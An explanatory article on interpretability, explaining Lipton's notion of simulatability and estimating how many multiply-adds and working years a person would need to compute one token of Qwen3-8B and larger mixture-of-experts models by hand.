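# Why a person cannot step through a billion-parameter neural network by hand

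## What does it mean for a person to step through a model?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, use billions of fixed numbers in these calculations. A pocket calculator can do each operation, and anyone can download the numbers of many such models. Yet the people who build these networks commonly call them black boxes, because seeing the arithmetic isn't enough for them to understand why the network gave one answer and not another. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to provide that understanding. One of its simplest ideas is that a person understands a model (a neural network, or any other rule that a computer has derived from data) only if the person could carry out the model's calculations.

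### Lipton's definition

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gave this idea its usual form. Papers of the time often called a model interpretable without defining the word, so Zachary Lipton sorted the meanings in use. Some concern explanations after the fact, such as a sentence of justification or a picture that highlights part of the input, which can be useful without revealing how the model works. Others concern transparency, which is about the mechanism itself. Lipton used the word simulatability for transparency of the whole model, as opposed to its separate parts or the algorithm that trained it.

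*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes simulatability in two ways. In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. The paper then suggests that, for a model to be fully understood, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters (the model's fixed numbers) and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". A revised version later printed in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, kept both descriptions.

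Lipton offered the second formulation as an illustration of the first, but a calculation can meet one demand and not the other. With enough paper, a person can divide one twenty-digit number by another without ever having the whole calculation in mind. Stepping through requires only that each step be manageable and that the steps end soon enough. That is usually the easier demand to meet, but nobody could carry out by hand a three-line program that repeats one addition a trillion times, even though anyone can understand it.

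In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tightened the definition slightly by requiring a person to run the model without a computer and reach the correct output, though their measure of the work allows for a calculator. Their practical example was a defence attorney who wants to check how a machine-learned model calculated a client's risk score. They regarded the ability to run a model by hand as a minimum requirement for calling it interpretable. Running a model correctly does not show that a person understands it, since a clerk may carry out every step without knowing what the calculation is for.

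The work of stepping through a model depends on whether one counts the whole model or only the part that a given prediction uses. Lipton made this point with decision trees. A decision tree is a branching chart of questions about the input (is the patient's blood pressure above 150?), in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A full tree with *d* levels of yes/no questions contains 2^*d* − 1 questions, but a single prediction uses only *d* of them. A ten-level tree has 1,023 questions, of which the person answers ten, and a twenty-level tree has 1,048,575, of which the person answers twenty. Answering twenty questions takes a few minutes, but nobody could work through the whole twenty-level tree in a reasonable time. Lipton concluded that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation that one prediction requires.

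The amount of computation can also vary from one input to the next. Slack and colleagues counted the elementary operations (fetching a number, comparing it, checking whether the tree ends there) for two inputs to the same tree. The first input took five questions and 17 operations to reach its leaf, and the second took ten questions and 32 operations.

Lipton granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but argued that human cognition is limited enough for the ambiguity to span perhaps only several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Someone who allows a minute and someone who allows a working year of 2,000 hours differ by a factor of 120,000, or about five orders of magnitude, and a limit far outside that range would be hard to defend. The ambiguity matters for mid-sized models, but a calculation that would take a thousand working years is too long under any reading of the word.

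If simulatability depends on a model's size and computation, then no class of models is inherently simulatable. Lipton drew this conclusion about linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees, which researchers had often described as interpretable. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, a calculation that a person could follow for a few inputs but not for a million. He thought that a large enough model of any of these kinds could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

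### A neural network worked by hand

A neural network consists of units. A unit, as Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define it, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more fixed number called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. For inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ*, weights *w*₁ to *wₙ* and bias *b*, the calculation is

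*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*, and then *a* = *f*(*z*).

Perhaps the most common choice for the function *f* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. During training, a computer adjusts the weights and biases to fit examples. Afterwards, they stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input. Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

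Take a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and a single output unit that gives its sum unchanged. Let the inputs be 3 and −1.

| Unit | Weights | Bias | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 0.5 and −1 | 0 | 0.5 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second hidden unit | −1 and 2 | 1 | (−1) × 3 + 2 × (−1) + 1 = −4 | 0 |
| Output unit | 2 and 3 | −1 | 2 × 2.5 + 3 × 0 − 1 = 4 | 4 |

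The output is 4. This calculation, from input to output, is called a forward pass, and a reader who has checked the table has stepped through a neural network in Lipton's sense.

Most of the work is multiply-adds. A multiply-add multiplies a weight by an activation (in the first layer, by an input) and adds the product to a running sum. The toy network needs six of them, one for each weight, counting the multiplication by zero. It also needs three bias additions (the first bias is 0) and two comparisons with zero. These other steps soon become negligible as layers grow. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiply-adds, but only 1,000 bias additions and 1,000 comparisons. The procedure requires no mathematical training. Slack and colleagues turned small networks into worksheets with blanks to fill in, one page for each layer, on which ReLU became an instruction to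 write down the larger of zero and the latest total.

A person using a decision tree can follow one path and ignore the rest, but every forward pass through the toy network uses every weight. Lipton had reason to separate a model's size from the computation needed to run it for trees, but for this network the two are the same number.

Jurafsky and Martin work through a network of the same shape with different numbers. All four hidden weights are 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. If both inputs are 1, the hidden activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. Someone who stopped there would have seen every number in the calculation but still not know what the network does. Working through the other three combinations of 0 and 1 shows that the output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, a function logicians call "exclusive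 or". A forward pass shows how the network computes one output, and a person may need many passes, or some other kind of insight, to see the overall pattern.

Language models apply the same arithmetic to text. A program first converts the text to numbers by cutting it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, and looking up a row of numbers for each token. The forward pass ends with one score for every token on the list, and the scores determine which token comes next. *Pen & Paper LM 160*, a miniature language model posted on a personal blog for people to run by hand, has 160 parameters, four hidden units and a list of 12 tokens, including TASK, PLAN, DO, CHECK and DONE. Its input is the current token and the one before it.

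Suppose the text so far is TASK, which fills both places at the start. The person looks up two rows of four numbers, adds them to the four hidden biases, and gets 0, −2, 2 and 4. ReLU turns the −2 into 0. The person then uses the output weights and biases to calculate 12 scores. PLAN scores 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 − 2 = 12, and no other token scores above 1, so PLAN comes next. The person begins again with TASK and PLAN in the two places. All four hidden activations are now zero, so the scores equal the output biases, and DO has the highest. Two more forward passes produce CHECK and DONE.

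Each new token therefore requires a complete forward pass, which here takes 48 multiply-adds. A pass uses only 72 of the 160 parameters, because the person skips the rows they don't look up. Even a language model is therefore larger than the part a person must work through in one pass, though the difference is much smaller than for a decision tree. Full-sized language models repeat the same cycle with far more units and layers, and with additional operations that relate the tokens of a text to one another.

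### Predicting an output without calculating it

Much of the literature now uses "simulatability" in another sense. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. There are two usual tests, neither of which requires people to carry out the model's calculations. In forward simulation, people see an input, often after studying explanations of the model's behaviour, and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

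People can predict a network's outputs fairly well without access to its calculation. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students studied 16 examples of a network's outputs and then predicted new ones. Before seeing any explanations, they correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. Hase and Bansal had balanced the test cases between the networks' correct and incorrect outputs, so a student who gave the true answer each time would have scored about 50%. Of the five kinds of explanation tested, only one clearly improved predictions about incomes, by about 11 percentage points, and none clearly improved predictions about reviews.

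The same holds for models far too large for anyone to calculate by hand. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes/no answers to altered versions of questions it had already answered. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and 63.4% of the time with it. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy also depended on how the question was altered. When the alteration changed a matter of degree, such as replacing "all" with "some", the volunteers were right more than 80% of the time. When it overturned an assumption in the question, they were right less than half the time, with or without the explanation.

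Success in such tests may depend little on knowledge of the model. Because studies with people are expensive, some researchers use language models instead, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines what these stand-ins do. In one condition, a stand-in received only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, with no explanations or examples of the studied model's behaviour. It still predicted more than 70% of the outputs on several datasets. The studied model had got half of the test cases wrong, so a score of 70% means the stand-in reproduced at least two in five of the model's errors. Poché and colleagues cautiously infer that the stand-ins mostly solved the task themselves and that the studied model tended to give the same answers. A person who guesses what a chatbot will reply is probably doing something similar.

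Stepping through a model is different from predicting its output. People predict from knowledge of the subject or experience of how the model usually behaves, so they go wrong when the model does something unexpected. Stepping through the calculation requires no knowledge of the subject. With the weights and enough time, a person could work out how a language model would continue a sentence in a language they cannot read, and barring slips, the result would match the model's output even if that output were bizarre. A good guess would not be enough for the attorney who wants to verify a score. Correctly anticipating what a model with billions of weights will output therefore does not meet Lipton's condition.

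A person can meet this condition for the toy network in about a minute. How long would it take for a modern language model, and how much memory and attention would a person need to keep track of so many numbers? Would some obstacle remain even for a person with unlimited years and patience?

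## How many calculations are in one forward pass?

The toy network needed six multiply-adds because it had six weights. A modern language model needs several billion, mainly because it has several billion weights. Nearly all such models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers that share one design but have different weights. A few of a transformer's dimensions are enough to calculate how many multiply-adds it needs.

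Qwen3-8B is a convenient example because its design is public. Qwen, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, released it as a free download in 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the model has 36 layers, and the configuration file Qwen published with the weights gives the widths. The most important width is 4,096, the length of the list of numbers that represents a token as it passes between layers.

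### One token's path through the layers

The calculation starts with a table that has one row of 4,096 numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. The person finds the token's row, called its embedding, and copies it out. This step requires no arithmetic.

Each layer begins with normalisation, which keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the layers. The person squares the 4,096 numbers, averages the squares and takes the square root of the average. They then divide every number by that root and multiply each result by a fixed weight.

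The model next computes three products, each like a layer of the toy network but without biases or ReLU. A set of 4,096 units takes the 4,096 numbers as inputs and produces a list called the query. Two smaller sets, of 1,024 units each, take the same inputs and produce the key and the value. Queries and keys determine how strongly one token affects another, and values carry the information that passes between tokens.

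In the attention stage, the person compares the token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token. The query has 32 pieces of 128 numbers, one for each "attention head". The key and the value have only eight pieces each, so four query pieces share each of them. After another small normalisation and an adjustment for the token's position in the text, the person multiplies each number in a query piece by the matching number in a key piece and adds up the 128 products to get a score. A function called softmax converts each head's scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. For each head, the person multiplies each token's value piece by that token's fraction and adds up the results, which leaves 128 numbers per head, or 4,096 in all.

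An output product passes these 4,096 numbers through another 4,096 units. The person adds the results to the list that entered the layer.

The feed-forward block, the last part of the layer, contains most of the layer's calculations. After a second normalisation, the person runs the list through two separate sets of 12,288 units. The person applies a smooth function similar to ReLU to the first set's results, then multiplies each by the matching result from the second set. A third set of units turns the 12,288 products back into 4,096 numbers, which the person again adds to the list.

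The list then goes through the next layer. After the 36th layer, the model normalises the list once more, and a final set of units calculates a score for every possible next token. The multiplications by weights add up as follows.

| Stage | Inputs × units | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| Value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
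| Output product | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Feed-forward block | 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 | 150,994,944 |
| One layer | | 192,937,984 |
| 36 layers | | 6,945,767,424 |
| Final scores | 4,096 × 151,936 | 622,329,856 |
| Total | | 7,568,097,280 |

One token therefore takes about 7.57 billion multiply-adds, not counting attention. The last row has 267 more units than it needs. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, but the configuration provides for 151,936, probably because that is a multiple of 128 and computer chips handle such sizes more efficiently. A person could leave out the spare units and do about a million fewer multiply-adds.

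The total also omits the normalisations, the position adjustment, the smooth function and the additions to the list. Together these take roughly 100,000 operations per layer, less than a tenth of 1% of the layer's work. *Computational Foundations*, an online textbook chapter on the arithmetic of these models, leaves such steps out of its count as negligible. Some of them are awkward by hand, though. The smooth function requires an exponential for each of 12,288 numbers in every layer, and the simplest pocket calculators have no exponential key.

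### Why the operations match the weights

A weight links one input to one unit. While the model processes a token, that input has a single value, so the model multiplies each of these weights by its input exactly once and adds the product to one sum.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) adds up the operations in each stage of a transformer and finds that a forward pass takes about 2*N* operations per token, where *N* is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables. Researchers still use this rule. The factor of two comes from counting each multiplication and each addition separately. Most AI papers count the same way and call the unit a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The 7.57 billion multiply-adds of Qwen3-8B are therefore 15.1 billion FLOPs.

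Kaplan and colleagues calculated that each layer of the standard transformer of 2020 has 12 times the square of the model's width in weights. At a width of 4,096, that is 201 million, only 4% more than the 193 million in a layer of Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B needs fewer weights for attention because its keys and values are shorter, but its larger feed-forward block adds back most of the difference.

Qwen3-8B has 8.19 billion parameters, about 0.62 billion more than the number of multiply-adds. Almost all of the difference is the embedding table, which has 151,936 rows, of which a token uses one. *How fast can an LLM go?*, a blog post that estimates the speed of language models, leaves out the embedding parameters for this reason. Some smaller models, including Qwen3-4B, use the same table to look up embeddings and to calculate the final scores, so their embedding parameters are also used in multiplications.

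The rule depends on the network's design. A network that sent each token through the same layers ten times would need about ten multiply-adds per weight. Ordinary transformers send each token through each layer once, and engineers call a transformer "dense" if every token uses all the weights in its layers. Lipton distinguished the size of a model from the computation behind one prediction, but for a dense model the two quantities are nearly equal.

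### How the cost grows with the text

Attention adds multiply-adds that involve no weights, because both numbers in each multiplication are activations. To compare a query with one token's key, the 32 heads need 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiply-adds. Adding that token's value to the weighted sum takes another 4,096. Over 36 layers this comes to 294,912 for each token that the model looks back on, counting the current token itself. The full cost of the token in position *t* is therefore

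7,568,097,280 + 294,912 × *t* multiply-adds.

For the hundredth token, attention takes 29 million multiply-adds, or 0.4% of the total. Its share rises to about 7% for the 2,048th token. *Computational Foundations* puts the share at about 4% for LLaMA-65B, an older model from Meta, with a text of 2,048 tokens. LLaMA-65B is twice as wide as Qwen3-8B. Attention takes a smaller share in a wider model because the number of weights grows with the square of the width, while the number of attention calculations grows in proportion to the width.

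Attention requires more multiply-adds than the weights once the text passes about 25,700 tokens, roughly a fifth of the longest text Qwen3-8B can handle. At that limit of 131,072 tokens, attention requires 38.7 billion multiply-adds for a single new token, five times as many as the weights.

Published formulas often show half this many calculations for attention. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for computer code, explains that each token is compared with earlier tokens but not later ones, so only half of all the possible pairs in a text require a comparison. The halved figure is an average over the whole text, since later tokens have more tokens before them. Kaplan and colleagues use this average, and in their formula attention takes as much work as the weights when the text's length in tokens is 12 times the model's width, which is 49,152 tokens for a width of 4,096. With or without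 the halving, doubling the length of a text doubles the work that involves weights and roughly quadruples the work of attention.

Developers have changed the design of attention to slow this growth. After a million tokens of text, a model with Qwen3-8B's attention would need 295 billion multiply-adds of attention for each new token, 39 times as many as its weights require. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two models from the company DeepSeek, describes layers that merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry and then compare each query with only some of the entries. Other layers merge many more tokens at a time and use all the entries. With a million tokens of text, the larger of the two models needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor needed, even though it uses more weights. These designs don't reduce the work of reproducing Qwen3-8B's output,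 which requires the attention that Qwen3-8B uses.

### A ten-token question and a hundred-token answer

Suppose someone gives Qwen3-8B a 10-token prompt and wants a 100-token answer, perhaps 75 English words. The model must first run all 10 prompt tokens through its 36 layers, because it uses their keys and values to process later tokens. It computes the final scores only for the last prompt token. Producing the first token of the answer this way takes 70.1 billion multiply-adds.

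After that, a person who has kept the keys and values of the earlier tokens needs to take only the newest token through the layers. Each new token takes between 7.57 and 7.60 billion multiply-adds, and the number rises slightly because of attention. The remaining 99 tokens of the answer require 751 billion in total.

The whole exchange takes 821 billion multiply-adds. Attention accounts for 1.8 billion of them, about 0.2%, so for short texts one can ignore it and count only the multiply-adds that use the weights. The figure of 7.57 billion is for a forward pass that processes one token, either at the start of a text or when the earlier keys and values are already stored. At one multiply-add every 10 seconds, even that single pass would take a person more than 10,000 working years.

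A person who threw away the old keys and values and reprocessed the full text for every new token, as in the pen-and-paper model, would need about 41 trillion multiply-adds to get the same answer, 50 times as many as someone who kept them. The software that runs language models stores these numbers instead of recalculating them.

### Models that use a fraction of their weights

Many of the largest models are not dense. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in most or all of its layers with a collection of smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. A small extra set of units, the router, calculates a score for each expert from the token's current list of numbers. The experts with the highest scores process the list, and the layer adds up their results, each multiplied by a number derived from its score. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025),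 a study of how such models improve with size, writes the output of the layer for a token with list *h* as

*o* = Σ *gᵢ* · *Eᵢ*(*h*),

where *Eᵢ*(*h*) is the result of expert *i*, *gᵢ* is its multiplier, and the sum includes only the selected experts. The other experts have no effect on the output for that token, so a person can skip their weights and still get exactly the right answer.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2 Base*, the description Moonshot AI published with the weights, gives enough detail to check where those parameters are. The model is 7,168 numbers wide and has 61 layers. Sixty of the layers each have 384 experts to choose from and one shared expert that every token uses. Each expert has two inner sets of 2,048 units, so it contains 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million, weights. The 385 experts in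 each of the 60 layers add up to 1.02 trillion weights, which is practically the entire model.

In each of 60 layers, a token uses eight of the 384 experts and the shared one. These experts contain 23.8 billion weights in total, and attention and the remaining parts bring the number of weights a token uses to 32 billion. The person must first calculate the router's scores for all 384 experts to find out which to skip, but this takes fewer than 3 million multiply-adds per layer.

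Kimi K2 is about 120 times as large as Qwen3-8B, yet it needs only about four times as many multiply-adds per token. Lipton proposed two subtypes of simulatability, one based on a model's size and the other on the computation needed to run it. The two measures differ widely for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters but does about as much computation per token as a dense model with 32 billion.

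Other mixture-of-experts models follow the same pattern. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) cites Mixtral 8x7B as an earlier, much smaller example. Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3, was the largest open model by parameter count when it came out in July 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists the model's size and how many parameters each token uses.

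| Model | Parameters | Parameters that one token uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 8.19 billion | 7.57 billion | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |

The gap is still far smaller than for a decision tree. Kimi K2 uses about one parameter in 31, whereas a prediction from the twenty-level tree uses about one question in 50,000. Developers could in principle keep adding experts without increasing the number each token uses, but both figures roughly tripled between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

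The saving also applies to only one token at a time. The next token may select different experts, and the person cannot know which until the calculation reaches each router. If tokens chose among Kimi K2's experts evenly and independently, the 109 tokens processed in the short-answer example would use about 90% of the experts in every layer. The actual share is probably lower, because tokens in one text are related and their choices are less even. A person working through a paragraph would still need most of the trillion weights within reach, although each token uses only 3% of them.

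## How long would one person take?

The time depends on how fast a person calculates. A few people have run computer programs on paper, and until the 1950s armies and laboratories employed people to do arithmetic all day. Reports of how long their work took are a basis for choosing a realistic pace for a multiply-add.

### Programs run on paper

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote a chess program before any computer could run it. Its rules scored each position by counting 1 point for a pawn, 10 for a queen, and smaller amounts for details such as how many squares a piece could move to. To choose a move, Turing had to look a few moves ahead, follow each series of captures to its end, and compare the scores of the resulting positions. In 1952 he did this with pencil and paper for a whole game against a colleague, Alick Glennie, and lost in 29 moves.

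*Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) gives two estimates of how long each move took Turing, more than half an hour and 15 to 20 minutes, without a source for either. The game would have taken him about 7 hours at 15 minutes a move and more than 14 hours at over half an hour a move. A modern computer chooses a move by the same rules in less than five thousandths of a second.

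Even at that pace, Turing did not carry out every calculation. The software company ChessBase turned his rules into a working program in 2004, and its moves differed from his in ten places, beginning with the first move. Turing had moved the pawn in front of his king two squares forward, but the program moved it one. The rules give the longer move 0.2 points more for advancing the pawn, but they also subtract the square root of the number of squares from which an enemy piece could attack the king. That number is two after the longer move and one after the shorter, so the longer move loses an extra 0.4 points and ends up 0.2 behind. Mathias Feist, who wrote the ChessBase version, concluded that Turing had dismissed the shorter move as obviously worse without working out its score. If Turing had done every calculation, he would have taken longer and chosen a different move.

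Ken Shirriff timed himself working by hand on SHA-256, a program that allows no such shortcuts. SHA-256 is a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any block of data into a number of fixed length, and Bitcoin "miners" run it repeatedly in search of a rare result. It repeats a short routine, called a round, 64 times. In each round, a person takes eight 32-digit binary numbers, shifts and compares their digits, and adds up the results. One round took Shirriff 16 minutes and 45 seconds (Shirriff, 2014, *Mining Bitcoin with pencil and paper*). The comparisons and shifts in a round produce 128 binary digits and the additions produce a few dozen more digits, so he wrote down a new digit about every six seconds.

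Trying one candidate block in Bitcoin takes 128 rounds. Shirriff did two, and at his pace all 128 would take 1.49 days without a break, or about four and a half eight-hour days. He thought he would get faster with practice. Someone with a free week could therefore step through a program in real use by hand.

But SHA-256 involves no multiplication, and Shirriff expected another part of Bitcoin, which multiplies very large numbers, to be "very painful" by hand. A neural network consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so the pace of people who used calculating machines is a better guide.

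### The pace of a person with a calculator

During the Second World War, the US Army needed firing tables, booklets that listed the angle gunners should set for each distance. Staff made them by calculating the paths of many shells step by step, using mechanical desk calculators that could multiply and divide.

Accounts differ on how long a person took to calculate one shell's path. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961), a history from the Army's ballistics laboratory, gives about 20 hours for a skilled person and a 60-second flight. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours, and *August 1946* (2002), in the physics newsletter *APS News*, gives up to 40. The Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to speed up this work, and ENIAC calculated a path in 30 seconds.

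None of these accounts gives the number of multiplications. Herman Goldstine, the mathematician who supervised the Army's calculations at the University of Pennsylvania, gave one in a conference talk published by the ACM (1987), a society of computer scientists. He said an average path took about 750 multiplications and at least 7 hours of a person's time, or about 34 seconds per multiplication. With the same 750 multiplications, the longer times of 12 and 20 hours would mean 58 and 96 seconds each. Goldstine's figures are the safer basis because the longer times may refer to longer flights with more multiplications.

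The multiplication itself took less than 34 seconds, because the 7 hours also covered additions, table lookups and writing down intermediate results. Goldstine explained that the usual methods relied on additions wherever possible because multiplication was the slow step for people.

Solving a set of linear equations is closer to the work of a neural network. The standard method is to multiply one equation by a number and add the result to another, repeatedly, until only one unknown remains. Nearly all the steps are multiply-adds. John Atanasoff, a physicist who designed an early electronic computer to solve such equations, estimated in 1940 that an expert needed about eight hours to solve eight equations with eight unknowns. Such a problem takes 400 to 500 multiplications and additions. Gustafson, in *The Quest for Linear Equation Solvers*, calculates that the expert spent about a minute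 on each operation, or two minutes on each multiply-add.

Gustafson assumes that Atanasoff was thinking of mechanical calculators and ten-digit numbers. He thinks the work would take about ten times as long with only pencil and paper. A language model needs much less precision in each weight. The published weights of Qwen3-8B have only two or three significant digits, so a person could enter them faster than Atanasoff's expert entered ten-digit numbers.

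People could also work faster than this in short bursts. In the early 1950s, a computer at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, took between five and ten seconds to multiply two eight-digit numbers, which was little faster than a desk machine, according to *Faster than Thought* (Bowden, 1953). In 1952 the Harwell mathematician Bart Fossey checked the computer's results by working through the same problem on a mechanical calculator. By his own account, reported by the Computer History Museum (2013), he kept level with the computer for about ten minutes, using every shortcut he knew, and stopped because he was satisfied that it was working correctly. A popular version of the story says he raced the machine for half an hour and gave up exhausted.

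Ten seconds for a multiply-add is therefore fast but possible. With a pocket calculator, the person reads a weight and an activation, types both, and presses a memory key that adds the product to a running total. That takes about a dozen keystrokes. Almost no one could do it in one second, since a typist who writes 100 words a minute presses only about eight keys a second. Judging by the wartime figures, people who calculated all day took closer to a minute.

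### One token in working years

Qwen3-8B needs 7.57 billion multiply-adds for one token. The table shows how long one person would take, working first nonstop and then 2,000 hours a year.

| Time per multiply-add | Without stopping | At 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 240 years | 1,050 years |
| 10 seconds | 2,400 years | 10,500 years |
| 1 minute | 14,400 years | 63,000 years |
| 2 minutes | 28,800 years | 126,000 years |

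These times assume that the person never slows down and never makes a mistake.

A person who takes 10 seconds per multiply-add completes 360 in an hour, about 2,900 in an eight-hour day, 720,000 in a year and 29 million in a 40-year career. The first unit in the first layer has 4,096 inputs, so the person would finish it partway through the second day. They would need 35 years to calculate the first layer's query, key and value. In the remaining five years they could do about a fifth of the output product, so they would not reach the feed-forward block.

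One person would need 268 years to compute the whole first layer. After all 36 layers, computing the scores for the next token would take about another 860 years. If each person worked for 40 years and then handed the work to a successor, producing the token would take 263 careers.

The count of multiply-adds leaves out some steps, but the time they would add is negligible beside 10,500 years. Normalisations and other small steps would add five years at the same pace. The feed-forward blocks also require about 442,000 exponentials, which would add another 18 years if the person spent five minutes on each with a printed table.

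The 100-token answer to a 10-token question would take one person 1.14 million working years. Larger models would take longer. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so a single token would take about 144,000 working years.

If Lipton's "reasonable time" can mean anything from a minute to a working year, a person working at this pace could do between six and 720,000 multiply-adds in that time. The toy network, with its six weights, would take one minute. Qwen3-8B would take 10,500 working years, or 1,050 at one multiply-add per second.

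### An estimate of 35,000 years

Someone on an internet forum calculated, with a chatbot's help, that a person would take about 35,000 years to work out one token from Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with almost as many parameters as Qwen3-8B. The calculation assumes the same 2,000-hour year as the table and one multiply-add every five seconds. That pace is twice as fast as the one behind the table's figure of 10,500 years, so the answer should be about half that figure, but it is more than three times that figure.

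The difference comes from the number of operations. The writer counted two multiply-adds for each of the 8 billion parameters, probably by misreading the usual rule of two operations per parameter. Each weight needs only one multiply-add, which is two operations. The writer then raised the total from 16 billion to 50 billion to allow for attention, the feed-forward layers and other calculations. But the 8 billion parameters already include the feed-forward weights, and attention adds less than 1% in a short text.

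Without the embedding table, the correct number is about 7.5 billion multiply-adds. At five seconds each, they take about 5,200 working years.

The post also compares the work with building a city. A short question and its answer might contain 15 to 40 tokens, which the post puts at between 500,000 and 1.5 million years of labour. By its figures, Brasília took 60,000 workers five years and housed half a million people, so the labour for the question and answer could build a city for one or two million. With the corrected count, the question and answer take 78,000 to 208,000 years of labour, enough at Brasília's rate for a city of roughly 130,000 to 350,000 people.

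### Which assumptions matter

The pace makes the largest difference. Going from one second to two minutes per multiply-add multiplies the time by 120, and by Gustafson's estimate, a person without a calculator would take ten times longer still with ten-digit numbers. Working hours matter less, since someone who worked around the clock all year would finish 4.4 times as fast as someone who worked 2,000 hours a year.

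Each new token also takes longer to compute as the text grows. At the 10-second pace, computing one at the end of the longest text Qwen3-8B can handle would take about 64,000 working years.

Even under the most favourable assumptions, one person could not finish the task. At one multiply-add per second, day and night, it would take 240 years, about twice the longest human life on record. Finishing in 80 years would mean starting at birth and doing three multiply-adds per second without a pause. Someone working normal hours for 40 years would have to do 26 per second.

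Rounding the numbers would not close this gap. If every weight and activation had a single digit, the person could recall each product from memory instead of using a calculator. They would still have to read two digits, recall their product and add it to a running total, and even if they did all of that in one second, they would only match the top row of the table. The rounded calculation would also no longer give the same answer as Qwen3-8B.

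At 10 seconds per multiply-add, one person could spend a 40-year career computing a single token from a dense model with at most about 29 million weights, less than half of 1% of the number that Qwen3-8B uses.

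## What would the task demand of memory and attention?

The figure of 10,500 working years for one token is for a person who never presses a wrong key or loses their place. When researchers had people run models far smaller than Qwen3-8B by hand, many participants got the wrong answer.

### People who ran small models by hand

Slack and colleagues paid 1,000 people $3.50 each to run three models in an online survey: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that converts its total into a probability) and a neural network. The neural networks were tiny; one with two inputs has seven units and 18 weights, three times as many weights as the toy network. Every model answered yes or no, and "yes" and "no" were each correct half the time, so guessing would score about 50%. Slack and colleagues analysed the results of the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they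 had made a full attempt.

| Model | Ran it correctly | Correct for a changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

These scores overstate how many participants ran the tree and the network correctly, because a person who makes a mistake can still mark the right box. If everyone who made a mistake had an even chance of marking the right box, about 54% ran the tree correctly and only about 20% the network.

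In the second task, participants saw a slightly changed input to the model they had just run. They could still see their finished worksheet, but they had no blanks for a new calculation and had to judge what the change would do. With the network, their score was statistically no better than guessing. Working through all seven units had not taught them how the network would respond to a small change, though many had probably made mistakes in their calculations.

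Some people needed more than 30 minutes to run a network once. Slack and colleagues suspect that people would have given up if no payment had been at stake. They had planned to include models with ten inputs, but dropped them because people in a pilot study took too long. They suggest that people may struggle with any model that needs more than about 100 elementary operations.

The evidence for that threshold is weak. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The models with the most operations were all neural networks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a long calculation from that of an unfamiliar kind of model. Some participants may not have understood the worksheets. Slack and colleagues also cite six earlier experiments, with 900 people in total, in which more complicated sets of rules made people slower but not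 significantly less accurate.

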